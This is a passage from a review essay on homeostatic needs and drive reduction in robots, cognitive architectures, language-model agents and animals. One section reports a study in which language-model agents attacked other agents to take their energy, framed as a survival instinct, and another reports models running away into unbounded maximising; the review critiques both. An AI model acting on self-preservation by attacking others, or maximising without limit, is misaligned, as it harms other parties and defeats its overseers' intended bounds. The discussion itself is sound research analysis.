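An obvious objection to all the helping experiments is that the designers built in the concern for others. Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5, and Albarracin and colleagues say that concern in their model does not arise from the agent's own needs. The experiments show only what coupling does once it exists. The usual candidates for its origin in animals are parents and evolution, and researchers have simulated evolution.

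Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved groups of eight simulated robots that collected food. A robot could keep the credit for an item or share it among the other seven. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when the group's relatedness exceeds the cost to the giver divided by the benefit to the others. If the giver loses 1 point and the others gain 4 in total, relatedness must exceed 0.25. Over 500 generations, sharing evolved whenever relatedness exceeded this cost-to-benefit ratio, across 25 combinations of relatedness and cost. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found a similar effect of relatedness in robots without memory. Clones evolved to help each other, while unrelated robots helped less often than expected by chance.

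Those robots evolved a behaviour directly, without needs or learned rewards driving it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, came closer to evolving the coupling. Their agents learned from the apples they collected plus an extra reward, which a small network with evolved settings computed from how well each player had recently done. In one game, five players shared an orchard that produced apples only if someone left it to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earned nothing.

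When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, the networks evolved to be selfish and cleaning was not worthwhile. Cooperation appeared when cooperative agents played mostly with each other. It also appeared when all five players shared one reward network and evolution selected that network by the group's total harvest. In the cleaning game, the successful network had evolved to reward a player when other players received rewards, a coupling much like Yoshida and Man's.

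The experimenters did not set that weight by hand, but they gave the network access to everyone's rewards and selected networks by the group's harvest. The rewards were apples rather than reductions in a bodily need. A more direct test would let w itself evolve from zero in homeostatic agents, some living among relatives and others among strangers.

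## Cognitive and social needs in architectures and language-model agents

The most direct way to extend homeostasis beyond the body is to add more needs. Khan's simulated animals needed company as well as food, and Metoyer's grid-world agents needed new views. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner went much further with PSI theory, a single model of perception, memory, emotion and problem solving. In this theory, a small set of inborn needs motivates everything a person does, including helping others, enjoying art and solving abstract problems.

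### One cycle of a PSI agent

A PSI agent has bodily needs, such as food, water and an undamaged body. It also needs affiliation, which it gets from signs that others accept it or from following a social norm. Its two cognitive needs are certainty and competence. Certainty falls when something unexpected happens or the agent cannot tell what to expect, and exploration restores it. Competence falls when the agent fails or expects to fail, and grows as the agent gets to know a task. Joscha Bach turned PSI theory into a program called MicroPsi, whose first version dates from 2003. The OpenCog project includes a simpler version called OpenPsi.

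Suppose a robot of this kind has a set point of 10 for every variable, an energy level of 6 and a certainty level of 5. The program first converts each need into an urge, a signal proportional to the deviation. With equal weights, the urges are 4 for energy and 5 for certainty.

The urges then adjust the modulators, which control how ready the agent is to act, how firmly it sticks to its current goal, how often it checks its surroundings, and how widely and deeply it searches its memory. A robot that is almost out of power might act sooner and plan in less detail. Dörner treats an emotion as a combination of modulator settings with pleasure or distress, so a PSI agent has no separate module for anger or fear.

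The agent chooses a goal based on the strength of each urge and its chance of satisfying it. Suppose it multiplies the two. A charger it can reach nine times out of ten scores 3.6, while an unexplored corridor where it has an even chance of learning something scores 2.5. The robot goes to the charger, even though its need for certainty is larger. If it is already exploring, however, its current goal gets a bonus called the selection threshold. With a bonus of 1.5, exploring scores 4 and the robot carries on. Without the bonus, it might keep switching between two goals with similar scores and reach neither.

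If the agent has a routine that has worked before, it uses that to pursue its goal. Otherwise it tries to construct a plan, and if planning fails, it explores or turns to another goal. When a need shrinks, the agent receives a pleasure signal, which strengthens the links between the need, the situation that met it and the actions that led there. When a need grows, the agent receives a distress signal. After a few successful trips to the charger, the agent treats it as a goal whenever energy is low, and treats the doorway on the way as a subgoal. The agent learns from reductions in drive, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, but this architecture adds modulators and a longer list of needs.

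A student who often gains certainty and competence by solving equations could come to treat solving them as a goal in the same way. This plausibly explains why the student sits down to work, but it explains much less about how the student finds the solution. Finding it depends on the agent's memory and planning procedures, and Dörner's theory assumes that many advanced strategies also require language. The needs help determine which problem the agent works on and how much effort it makes, provided the program can measure competence, which is itself difficult.

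Frank Detje published a comparison of PSI agents with people on complex computer tasks in 2000, and Dörner and colleagues published others over the next few years. By adjusting the modulator settings, the researchers could make an agent perform much like people with a particular type of personality. Evolving the settings to suit a simulated environment also reproduced some of the differences between individuals.

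With so many adjustable settings, a good match is weak evidence for the theory. A stricter test would fit the settings to a player on one task and predict the same player's behaviour on another. Many of the theory's other quantities, such as how fast memories fade, are engineering choices with little experimental support. The comparisons mainly test the modulators, and they do not show that a need for competence or certainty would lead an agent to form abstract goals.

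### Every goal as a regulated variable

Ron Sun's CLARION architecture also separates motivation from problem solving, combining fast motivational signals with slower, explicit goals. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) describe it as a close precursor of their own design because CLARION's drives depend on context, vary in strength and can act together.

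In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) went further and proposed treating every goal, habit and thought as a variable with a target. These variables can last a lifetime, like a career goal, or only a moment, like the goal of raising a hand. On this view, a person who fasts is still following homeostasis, because the resolve to fast is a regulated variable that competes with hunger. Kelkar argues that reaching a goal or completing a thought feels good, and that by definition only things that affect homeostasis can feel good or bad.

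This argument makes cognition homeostatic by definition, but the agent still has no reliable measure of how far it is from a goal. The feeling of completing a thought cannot serve as one, because a wrong proof can feel as finished as a correct one.

Kelkar proposes, but does not implement or test, an agent that uses no explicit reward. The agent would store sequences of events that had brought a variable closer to its target, then replay one that fitted the present situation. This could work for putting on a sweater on a cold night, but an agent cannot have stored a sequence that led to a proof nobody has found. Kelkar suggests that replaying possible futures might allow planning, but lists how this would emerge as an open question.

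### Needs for a conversational agent

Mikeda and Goertzel adapted OpenPsi for an agent that has no body and acts mainly by talking. Its variables include competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, nurturing, and legitimacy, which means staying within ethical and safety limits. Each has a target band, so that the agent does not, for example, try to nurture its user without limit. The urge for each need is:

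u = ω · φ(t − n)

Here t is the target, ω is the importance of the need, and φ is a curve that can rise slowly for small gaps and steeply for large ones. With a typical S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), where x is the gap, a gap of 0.2 gives an urge of about 0.05 and a gap of 0.6 gives about 0.73. The agent can therefore ignore several needs with small gaps and still respond strongly to one with a large gap.

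Mikeda and Goertzel make a slip in defining n as the need deficit, because their formula subtracts n from the target. Suppose the target for affiliation is 0.8 and the present level is 0.2, so the deficit is 0.6. If n is the deficit, the formula gives a gap of only 0.2. If the level then rises to 0.6, the deficit falls to 0.2, but the gap in the formula grows to 0.6. The urge for company would therefore be weakest when the agent was most isolated. The equation works as intended only if n is the present level. Even then, a rising curve creates no urge to lower a variable that has passed its target.

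After computing its urges, the agent sets six modulators. For example, arousal depends on the sum of the urges, and the agent thinks in more detail when its urges are strong but not pressing. It then interprets the situation, lists possible actions, scores them and acts. Mikeda and Goertzel distinguish feelings from emotions. A feeling summarises the agent's needs and modulators before it acts. An emotion labels the outcome afterwards by comparing the actual change in needs with the change the agent expected, so it resembles a prediction error.

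They illustrate the cycle with a meditation guide whose user arrives in distress. The agent's urges for nurturing, closeness and competence rise, which produces a feeling of concern. A fast evaluation scores empathising highest, while a slower one scores empathising and then guiding the user's breathing highest. The agent blends the two scores and chooses the second option. If the user responds well, the agent becomes more likely to do the same in similar conversations. It can also choose silence when that serves its needs best.

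In another example, someone asks a research agent to summarise the literature on memory consolidation during sleep. The request is so broad that it raises the agent's need to reduce uncertainty, and the agent asks a clarifying question before searching. A need could plausibly guide reasoning in this way, although a language model with a simple instruction to clarify vague requests might do the same.

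The scoring rule is meant to prevent success on one consideration from hiding failure on another. For each goal, the agent takes the geometric mean of the considerations in favour of an action, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5. It then multiplies the result by 1 minus the strength of each objection, so an objection of strength 1 reduces that goal's score to zero. But the agent adds the weighted scores for its different goals. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. An action that scores 0.9 for nurturing and zero for legitimacy gets 0.45, while one that scores 0.4 for both gets 0.40, so the agent chooses the illegitimate action. For an objection to veto an action, a designer would have to apply it to the whole sum.

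Mikeda and Goertzel report no tests of the design, so it is not yet known how well it works. They present it as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system, and both conversations are worked examples they wrote themselves. They also give no procedure for estimating a level of affiliation or competence from what a user types, and every later step depends on those estimates.

### Needs written into a prompt

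Other designers have added needs to language models more simply, by describing them in the prompt. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gave simulated characters hunger, health and energy, along with emotions and a measure of closeness to other characters. The characters adapted their daily activities and conversations as these states changed.

Desire-driven Autonomy (D2A), presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, simulates daily life with an agent that acts on its desires rather than on a task set by a user. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) traces those desires to a psychological theory of needs. Mikeda and Goertzel credit D2A with showing that internal motives can improve an agent's behaviour. They object that its desires are text in a prompt rather than lasting deficits, and that it has no separate modulators and no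 way to learn from the results of its actions.

Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, used a formula for bodily needs. At each step, hunger or fatigue rises by a natural increment and falls by the amount the agent's last action satisfied, up to a maximum. For example, a hunger of 0.4 with an increment of 0.1 and a meal worth 0.3 becomes 0.2. For safety and social needs, a language model reads about recent events and judges how much each one changed the need. A rejection, for instance, might raise the need for company.

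The model then proposes ways to meet the active need and scores each one for the agent's attitude to it, other people's likely approval and feasibility. In a sample prompt, cooking dinner scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while ordering a delivery scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, cooking averages 0.80 and delivery 0.67. The score does not include how much either meal would reduce hunger, so the need determines the kind of activity but has little direct influence on the choice between dinners.

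Yan and colleagues compared their agents' movements with those of 159 people in Beijing over seven days. Removing the needs module raised the error in how far agents ranged from 0.023 to 0.371, and the error in the number of places they visited each day from 0.038 to 0.433. It also made their sequences of intentions less realistic. Real movements are a better standard than another language model's rating of how human the behavior looks. However, the researchers removed the whole module at once and did not test a fixed timetable, with lunch at noon and sleep at night, which might have achieved much of the same improvement.

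An agent can also behave realistically without regulating its needs. Suppose a program raises an agent's hunger every hour, lowers it after each meal and writes the current value into the prompt. The value influences what the language model chooses, and the choice changes the value, forming a feedback loop like a thermostat's, with the model in the position of the gas valve. But if the model also writes the value, it can reduce a character's hunger after a pleasant chat, although nobody has eaten. Hunger is then only part of the character's description, and nothing is being regulated. Yan and colleagues' agents fall in between, because the paper gives a formula for hunger but the published prompts have the model update it.

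Even a genuine loop of this kind lacks the learning that Dörner and Hull had in mind. Meeting the need does not change the model's weights, so any improvement depends on records the model can read later. As in most homeostatic agents, an unmet need also does not damage the agent's computation, so a model with an unmet need can still write fluently, even about starvation.

One way to test whether the number regulates behaviour is to vary the number and the wording around it separately. If it does, changing the number should affect behaviour much more than changing the wording.

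### A survival instinct or a survival story

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt described these rules and the available actions, which included sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but gave no goal.

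In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another test, the researchers instructed an agent to fetch treasure from the north and warned that the poison in its path would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model behaved as described.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
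|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models survival-oriented habits. They see GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the game version as a sign that its aggression was a genuine survival instinct and not strategic play. But the result fits at least as well with the model continuing a story and having no such instinct. Adding one sentence about a game changed the story but left the energy levels, energy use and the rule about death unchanged, so a system regulating its energy would have had the same reason to attack.

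The evidence for either reading is weak. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the published averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials in one version and one of six in the other. A difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The table also contradicts the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

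The poison test also has a simpler explanation. The danger did change some models' behaviour, since every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed in all trials when the path was safe. But models that stopped at the edge may have judged the task impossible, because an agent that dies on the way cannot collect the treasure. The models that always obeyed advanced about 6.7 cells on average through the poison, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe path, which suggests that many died before arriving.

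The energy variable also had no upper limit, so the study could not show whether a model would stop at a set point. In a separate run with plentiful food, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This comparison is closer to a test of regulation than the attacks are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all eight models.

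### Paying for thought with energy

In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli connected energy to the model's own computation. Every word fragment, or token, that an agent generated cost energy, and an agent with no energy left could not act until another agent donated some. The cost of one call to the model was:

C = 0.015 × T × √S

T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A 2,000-token response therefore took 60 units from a 4-billion-parameter model and 90 from a 9-billion-parameter model. Agents received 200, 500 or 800 units for correctly answering an easy, medium or hard exam question, and nothing for a wrong answer. So an unmet need could stop an agent from thinking, much as Man and colleagues wanted for their digit classifier.

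Hansen and colleagues placed five small open models (Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) in a shared 30-round simulation and repeated each condition with five different random selections of questions. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, no agent donated anything. The three smallest models stayed active throughout, while Qwen3-8B lasted 14 rounds on average and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 5.2.

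When the goal was instead to maximise the group's total energy, agents began donating, mostly to the two larger models. Gemma donated on 29 per cent of its turns and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The larger models stayed active longer, for 19.2 and 10.4 rounds. Changing this one instruction had an effect similar to the coupling that Yoshida and Man built into their agents' drives.

The donations probably worked against the goal, however. In the competitive condition, Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.38 units for every unit it spent. At that rate, giving it 100 units would return 38, a net loss of 62 for the group. Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's ability to earn, but a group effectively maximising its energy would have left the model inactive. The agents may have responded to the idea of rescuing a companion without calculating what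 the rescue would return.

Other changes to the environment had clearer effects. When the researchers stopped deducting extra energy for size, every agent stayed active and none donated, so the donations depended on agents running out of energy. When agents had no record of earlier rounds, they attempted 57 per cent of hard questions in the competitive condition, up from 38 per cent. Seeing past results in the prompt had apparently made them more cautious, without any change to the models' weights.

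These agents faced a real shortage but had no set point. Their instructions were to survive and maximise energy, so it was correct for them to keep collecting energy when they already had plenty. With only five runs and models of at most 9 billion parameters, the results also do not show how models much larger than these would behave.

### From balancing to maximising

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether models could keep variables in range. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, which raised an internal variable by the same amount. The variable then changed at random, with a downward tendency. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but lost 10 points for each unit of deviation whenever the variable was more than 10 units from its target. The prompt contained the rules, the current values and a full record of previous steps and rewards.

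Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten runs of 100 steps. With a single variable to regulate, both mostly kept it near the target and took no action when it was too high. This is good evidence that a need described in a prompt can regulate behaviour when a separate program tracks the score.

With two independent variables, the same models often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced both variables for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second even though it was already above its target, and it ended 227 units too high. In another run, the amount the model chose to consume for the second variable rose from 15 to 20, 25 and 30, and continued rising, with a few interruptions, to 325. By then the variable was almost 11,000 units above its target, and the model was earning 325 points for consumption while losing about 110,000 for the excess.

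In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from that run, the first variable stays within 10 units of its target. The model was therefore still regulating one variable correctly while it let the other run out of control.

Another test used two totals that could grow without limit but brought diminishing returns. At each step, the model could add up to 10 units, split between the totals, and it lost points for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put them all into the first total, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. At the last step, adding 10 units to the larger total earned about 0.9 points, while adding them to the smaller one would have earned about 6.3, not counting an imbalance penalty of 460. GPT-4o mini made the same kind of mistake in a run where the prompt explicitly recommended balance.

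Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the runaway maximisers that AI safety researchers worry about. They suggest that models may revert to maximising when uncertain, that training may have favoured adding rewards together, or that a model copies the pattern of its own recent answers. The steady increases of 5 fit the last explanation particularly well, because they look like a number sequence that the model is continuing. Removing the record of past answers would be a simple test, since the task can be solved from the current values alone. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. The published experiments do not include this test.

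The study also leaves unclear how often these failures occur. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose examples to illustrate types of failure and give no overall scores, though they say that some runs succeeded from start to finish. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested, so the results show that this kind of drift can happen but don't establish that current models are prone to it.

A homeostatic reinforcement learner is less prone to this failure because its program recalculates the drive from the same formula at every step, however many times the agent has acted before. A language-model agent could get the same protection from a program that calculates how each proposed action would change the drive and rejects those that would make it worse. Since the two variables in the test were independent, a designer could also ask the model about each one separately, much as Dulberg and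 colleagues gave each need its own network. Either change would move part of the regulation from the language model to ordinary code, which works only when the designer can specify the variables and their targets.

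## Whether people and animals treat abstract goals as needs

People pursue many abstract goals, such as finishing a crossword or saving for a house. If the brain regulates these goals as it regulates hunger, homeostatic reinforcement learning might extend to them without a new mechanism. Yoshida and colleagues cite research on money and social contact as signs that it could. Older experiments on curiosity led many psychologists to the opposite view.

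Thirst is a useful standard for judging this evidence. An animal values water more the longer it goes without and less as it drinks, until it has had enough. A goal can be valuable without following this pattern. For instance, a stamp collector may want the hundredth stamp as much as the first.

### Puzzles without food

By the early 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had found that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for long periods without a food reward. The monkeys also learned complicated tasks without first going hungry or thirsty. Sidowski and Lindsley write in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir of Harlow's career, that food, water and sex were neither necessary nor sufficient to produce this behaviour. Molinaro and Collins (2023) write in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that psychologists coined the phrase "intrinsic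 reward" to describe it.

Hull's theory allowed for learned drives, so a defender could suppose that the monkeys had come to associate puzzles with food. That defence works less well for a rat experiment by Mahut and Havelka, described in Hebb's (1955) *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*. The rats could reach food by a short, direct path or a longer, variable one that involved searching, and they very often took the longer one. Food cannot explain this preference, because both paths led to it. A hungry agent that discounts future reward and has no other need should always take the short path.

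Hebb also recalled an experiment in a city school, where about 600 pupils aged 6 to 15 learned that they no longer had to do any work. The punishment for disturbing others was to go out and play, and the reward for good behaviour was more work. Within a day or two, all the pupils found that they preferred some work to none. This is weaker evidence, because the pupils may have worked for approval or company rather than for the work itself, and Hebb mentions no comparison group.

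Results like these weakened drive reduction as a general theory, although it still worked for hunger and thirst. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a chapter on the psychologist Edward Deci's research, explains that neither drive theory nor behaviourism could account for play and exploration, which seemed to be rewarding in themselves.

### Adding a drive for curiosity

Several psychologists tried to rescue the theory by adding drives to explore, to manipulate objects or to satisfy curiosity. Zuckerman notes in *Theoretical Background* that these drives came from novelty or tension within the brain, unlike hunger, which comes from a recurring shortage in the body's tissues.

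Hebb accepted that drive theory needed an exploratory drive, but warned against multiplying drives "beyond reason". If the only evidence for a puzzle drive is that monkeys solve puzzles, the drive explains nothing. A theorist could invent a drive for any behaviour, even stamp collecting, so no behaviour could count against the theory. The same objection applies when a designer gives an artificial agent a new need for each behaviour it is supposed to show.

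A new drive is more convincing if it also predicts something else, such as a craving that grows with deprivation. An experiment by Bexton, Heron and Scott provided some evidence of such a craving. They paid students 20 dollars a day, far more than the students could earn elsewhere, to lie in comfort and see, hear and touch almost nothing. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy and wanted almost any kind of stimulation. Some asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. One left for a labouring job that paid 7 or 8 dollars a day.

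The students' craving resembled thirst in that it grew over several hours, although their bodily needs were met. It is less clear whether they ever had enough, and Harlow's monkeys showed little sign of tiring of their puzzles. Curiosity may therefore have a lower limit that people work to stay above, but no set point.

After four or five hours, the students also reported that they could not follow a connected train of thought, and they did worse on problems and intelligence tests. Hebb had previously argued that the brain is active by nature and needs no separate drive, but abandoned that view partly because of this result. Hebb now identified drive with arousal, a general state of alertness that energises behaviour but does not direct it. Drive in this sense is closer to a modulator than to a need, so it could help explain why a person can think at all, but not why they think about a particular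 subject such as algebra.

### Goals as set points

*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) returns to drive reduction to solve a problem in reinforcement learning. Nothing in nature awards points as a video game does, so an animal has to work out for itself how good an outcome is. They propose that people learn new set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that the brain computes reward as Keramati and Gutkin's agents do, from the reduction in distance to all the set points together. The state can also drift by itself. Unpaid credit card debt, for example, grows much as thirst does.

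As with food and water, Euclidean distance favours balance. Someone who is 6 units short of both a savings target and a fitness target gains more from 1 unit of each (a reward of 1.41) than from 2 units of savings alone (1.27).

Juechems and Summerfield cite early conditioning experiments in which animals valued a cue for both food and water more than a cue for only one of them. This result fits the theory, but it also fits ordinary economics, which doesn't require a set point. If each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, a mixture is better than a large amount of one good.

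Juechems and Summerfield also cite how shoppers respond to a third option. People choosing between an expensive, high-quality product and a cheap, poor one shift towards the expensive one when an even more expensive and better product is added, because the original expensive product now looks like a compromise. Neither a fixed value for each product nor a fixed set point can explain the shift, since the original two products are still the same distance from the set point. The set point would have to move with the options available. They allow for this, but it makes the theory harder to test.

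### Money

The theory's most distinctive prediction concerns what happens when someone reaches a target. If more money is always better, a taxi driver should work longer on days when each hour pays more, but a driver with a daily target should go home early on those days. Camerer and colleagues reported in 1997 that New York taxi drivers tended to go home early.

Working to a daily target costs the driver money. If the target is $200, the driver works 10 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $25 an hour, earning $400 for 18 hours. Working 9 hours each day would have earned $405.

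This is the best evidence for a set point for money, because the drivers apparently chose the target themselves and kept to it at some cost. Economists have since disputed the finding, and drivers may stop early for other reasons. For example, a busy shift may be more tiring, in which case the limit is on fatigue.

People also divide their money into mental accounts. Someone with $50 left over from a holiday budget may spend it on treats rather than on a credit card bill. Juechems and Summerfield take this as a sign that people have several financial goals, which seems right. But an agent that minimised its total distance from all its goals would put the $50 wherever it reduced that distance most. Mental accounts are therefore also evidence against the idea that people combine their goals in this way.

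Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that reaching a target often doesn't end the desire for money. A person who has saved $10,000 may start to want $20,000. The theory can describe this as a new set point, but unless it predicts when and how far the set point will move, it could describe any pattern of saving or spending the same way.

Targets can also change how people and animals take risks. Small birds called juncos forage more riskily when they need more energy to survive a cold night. Suppose a bird is 4 units short at dusk and can choose between a certain 2 units and a coin toss for 4 units or nothing. It will die if it takes the certain option, but the toss gives it an even chance of surviving. Juechems and Summerfield count this behaviour as evidence for their view, since the bird is comparing its reserves with a target. However, an agent that used the squared drive would make the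 wrong choice, because the certain option has a reward of 12 and the toss an average of 8. The bird's behaviour suggests that it must reach a threshold, rather than just reduce its distance from a target.

### Lions and elephants

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2019), in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, used a virtual zoo to test the idea of balancing goals. People in a brain scanner repeatedly chose between offers of lions and offers of elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units.

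The players' choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on which animal they were short of. Activity in one area at the front of the brain increased with the imbalance between the two animals. Activity in another area reflected how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals.

The rules of the game make the choices hard to interpret. Suppose a player with 2 lions and 6 elephants can add either 3 lions or 4 elephants. Adding lions raises the pay to 5, while adding elephants leaves it at 2, so someone who cared only about money would also choose the lions. The experiment shows that people can keep two quantities in balance when paid to, and roughly where the brain tracks the imbalance, but not that they would do so for goals of their own. Juechems and Summerfield similarly note that lions and elephants were both eventually converted into money,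 and they call the evidence preliminary.

In an earlier gambling study, the gambles were independent, so players had no reason to keep a running total of their winnings. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, tracked the total anyway. This is better evidence that the brain spontaneously keeps something like an internal state for money. But a regulator must also compare that state with a target and act on the difference, and these players had no target.

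### Company

Research on mice provides much stronger evidence of regulation. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent in contact, although the effect levelled off after about five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

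The researchers found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that also controls hunger and thirst. One group was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when a companion arrived. The other became active when the mice were reunited, and many of its cells inhibit the first group. This creates a negative feedback loop in which isolation leads the mouse to seek company, and company switches off the first group.

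Liu and colleagues then used light to control the neurons. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already lived in a group seek more contact, and mice avoided a chamber where the neurons were activated. Activating the neurons before a reunion made the mice more sociable afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect. Suppressing the neurons made the mice less sociable. These experiments show that the neurons help cause the behaviour, whereas the scans of zoo players show only a correlation between brain activity and behaviour.

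Touch was the main signal of company. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact after three days as mice kept completely alone. Running through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times reduced an isolated mouse's need for company, but running through a bare tunnel did not. Soft cloth apparently substitutes for company much as saccharin substitutes for food. Harlow had similarly found that infant monkeys became attached to cloth-covered models of a mother at least as much for the comfort of touching them as for milk.

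Two parts of the mechanism are still unclear. The isolation neurons stop firing as soon as a companion arrives, but the mice keep seeking contact for much longer, so something else must store how much company they have missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that neurons downstream may do this. The experiments also tested the effects of too little company, but not of too much. Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice less sociable but had no effect on mice that already lived in a group, so there is no sign yet of an upper limit on how much company mice want.

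The study used only female mice, mostly of two strains, and strains differed widely in how strongly they responded to isolation. People may respond differently from mice. The students in the isolation experiment asked for recordings of human speech, perhaps because they missed company, but they were also deprived of nearly everything else.

Liu and colleagues' results support giving artificial agents a need for contact, as Khan did. A need can evidently concern something outside the body and still work like hunger. But mice sense company through their skin and have an evolved circuit that processes this touch. Nobody has found an equivalent sense organ or circuit for abstract goals such as reaching a savings target or completing a proof.

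### Goals that become rewarding on instruction

Abstract goals can take effect much faster than any need could evolve. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports six experiments. In the first, 54 participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract pattern that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal, while a wrong answer produced a different pattern. The participants learned from these patterns even though they had no previous reason to value either one.

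Participants learned less well from goal patterns than from points, even when the goal pattern stayed the same throughout a round. Their accuracy was probably 3 to 10 percentage points lower. It fell further as the number of different goal patterns in a round rose from one to four, although only one mattered at a time and participants recognised it just as reliably.

In a second experiment, the number of goal images stayed the same but the rule for identifying them changed. In some rounds a single feature, such as a filled-in shape, identified every goal. In others, participants had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better with the single-feature rule. Molinaro and Collins infer that people first hold a goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning, and later replace it with a short rule that they can apply automatically.

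If that is right, instructed goals differ from hunger. The body keeps signaling hunger, so a person does not have to remember it, but nothing restores an instructed goal once a person loses track of it.

The experiments also show no sign of a set point. Participants were not deprived of goal patterns beforehand, and they had no quota after which further patterns stopped counting. Describing each trial as creating a need of size 1, which the goal pattern reduces to 0, adds nothing, because the same description fits the points or any other reward. A better test would give people a quota of 20 patterns, with no bonus for reaching it, and then let them continue. If people stopped learning from the patterns after the twentieth, they would be treating the quota as a set point.

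Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, also show that goals strongly influence behaviour, but they do not show regulation. They asked people to pick either the best or the worst item from a set, so an attractive item was a poor choice when the task was to find the worst. Behaviour and brain activity depended mainly on how well an item fitted the current instruction, and less on how rewarding it was.

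Many personal goals work as reference points, which separate success from failure and are easy to mistake for set points. Molinaro and Collins mention marathon runners, whose satisfaction depends on the time they had aimed for. Most runners who aim for 4 hours would presumably be delighted to finish in 3 hours 55 minutes. If the target were a set point like body temperature, that time would be as bad as 4 hours 5 minutes, because both are 5 minutes away. A designer could penalize only times slower than the target, but the runner would still gain nothing from beating it.

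### Choosing a goal and sticking to it

In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly (2020) tries to explain how goals of this kind could grow out of needs. He divides a goal into three parts, each handled mainly by a different area of the frontal cortex. The first is an outcome that matters biologically, such as food or social contact, the second is a plan for getting it, and the third is an estimate of whether it is worth the effort. The three parts influence each other until they settle on a combination that fits. In this account, no goal is completely arbitrary, because every goal includes a biologically important outcome.

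O'Reilly's group built a simulated rat that works this way. It lives in a cross-shaped maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places, and each run begins with two needs, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins. The rat considers what it can see, what it needs and risks such as rotten meat, then commits to one target. A dopamine-like signal then rewards each step of progress towards that target.

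*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly et al., 2014) argues that people likewise judge value differently once they commit to a goal. They weigh benefits and drawbacks carefully beforehand, but afterwards progress towards the goal matters more to them than almost anything else. This could explain why people procrastinate, since a goal that is hard to abandon calls for caution at the start, and why they finish a computer game they no longer enjoy.

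Drive reduction alone would predict more switching between goals. Suppose a hungry student is two problems from the end of an assignment. If the student acted on the sum of all their needs, they would stop as soon as a meal would reduce their drive more than the next problem would. On O'Reilly's account, hunger has much less influence until the student finishes or gives up. The selection threshold in a PSI agent has a similar effect because it gives a bonus to the current goal.

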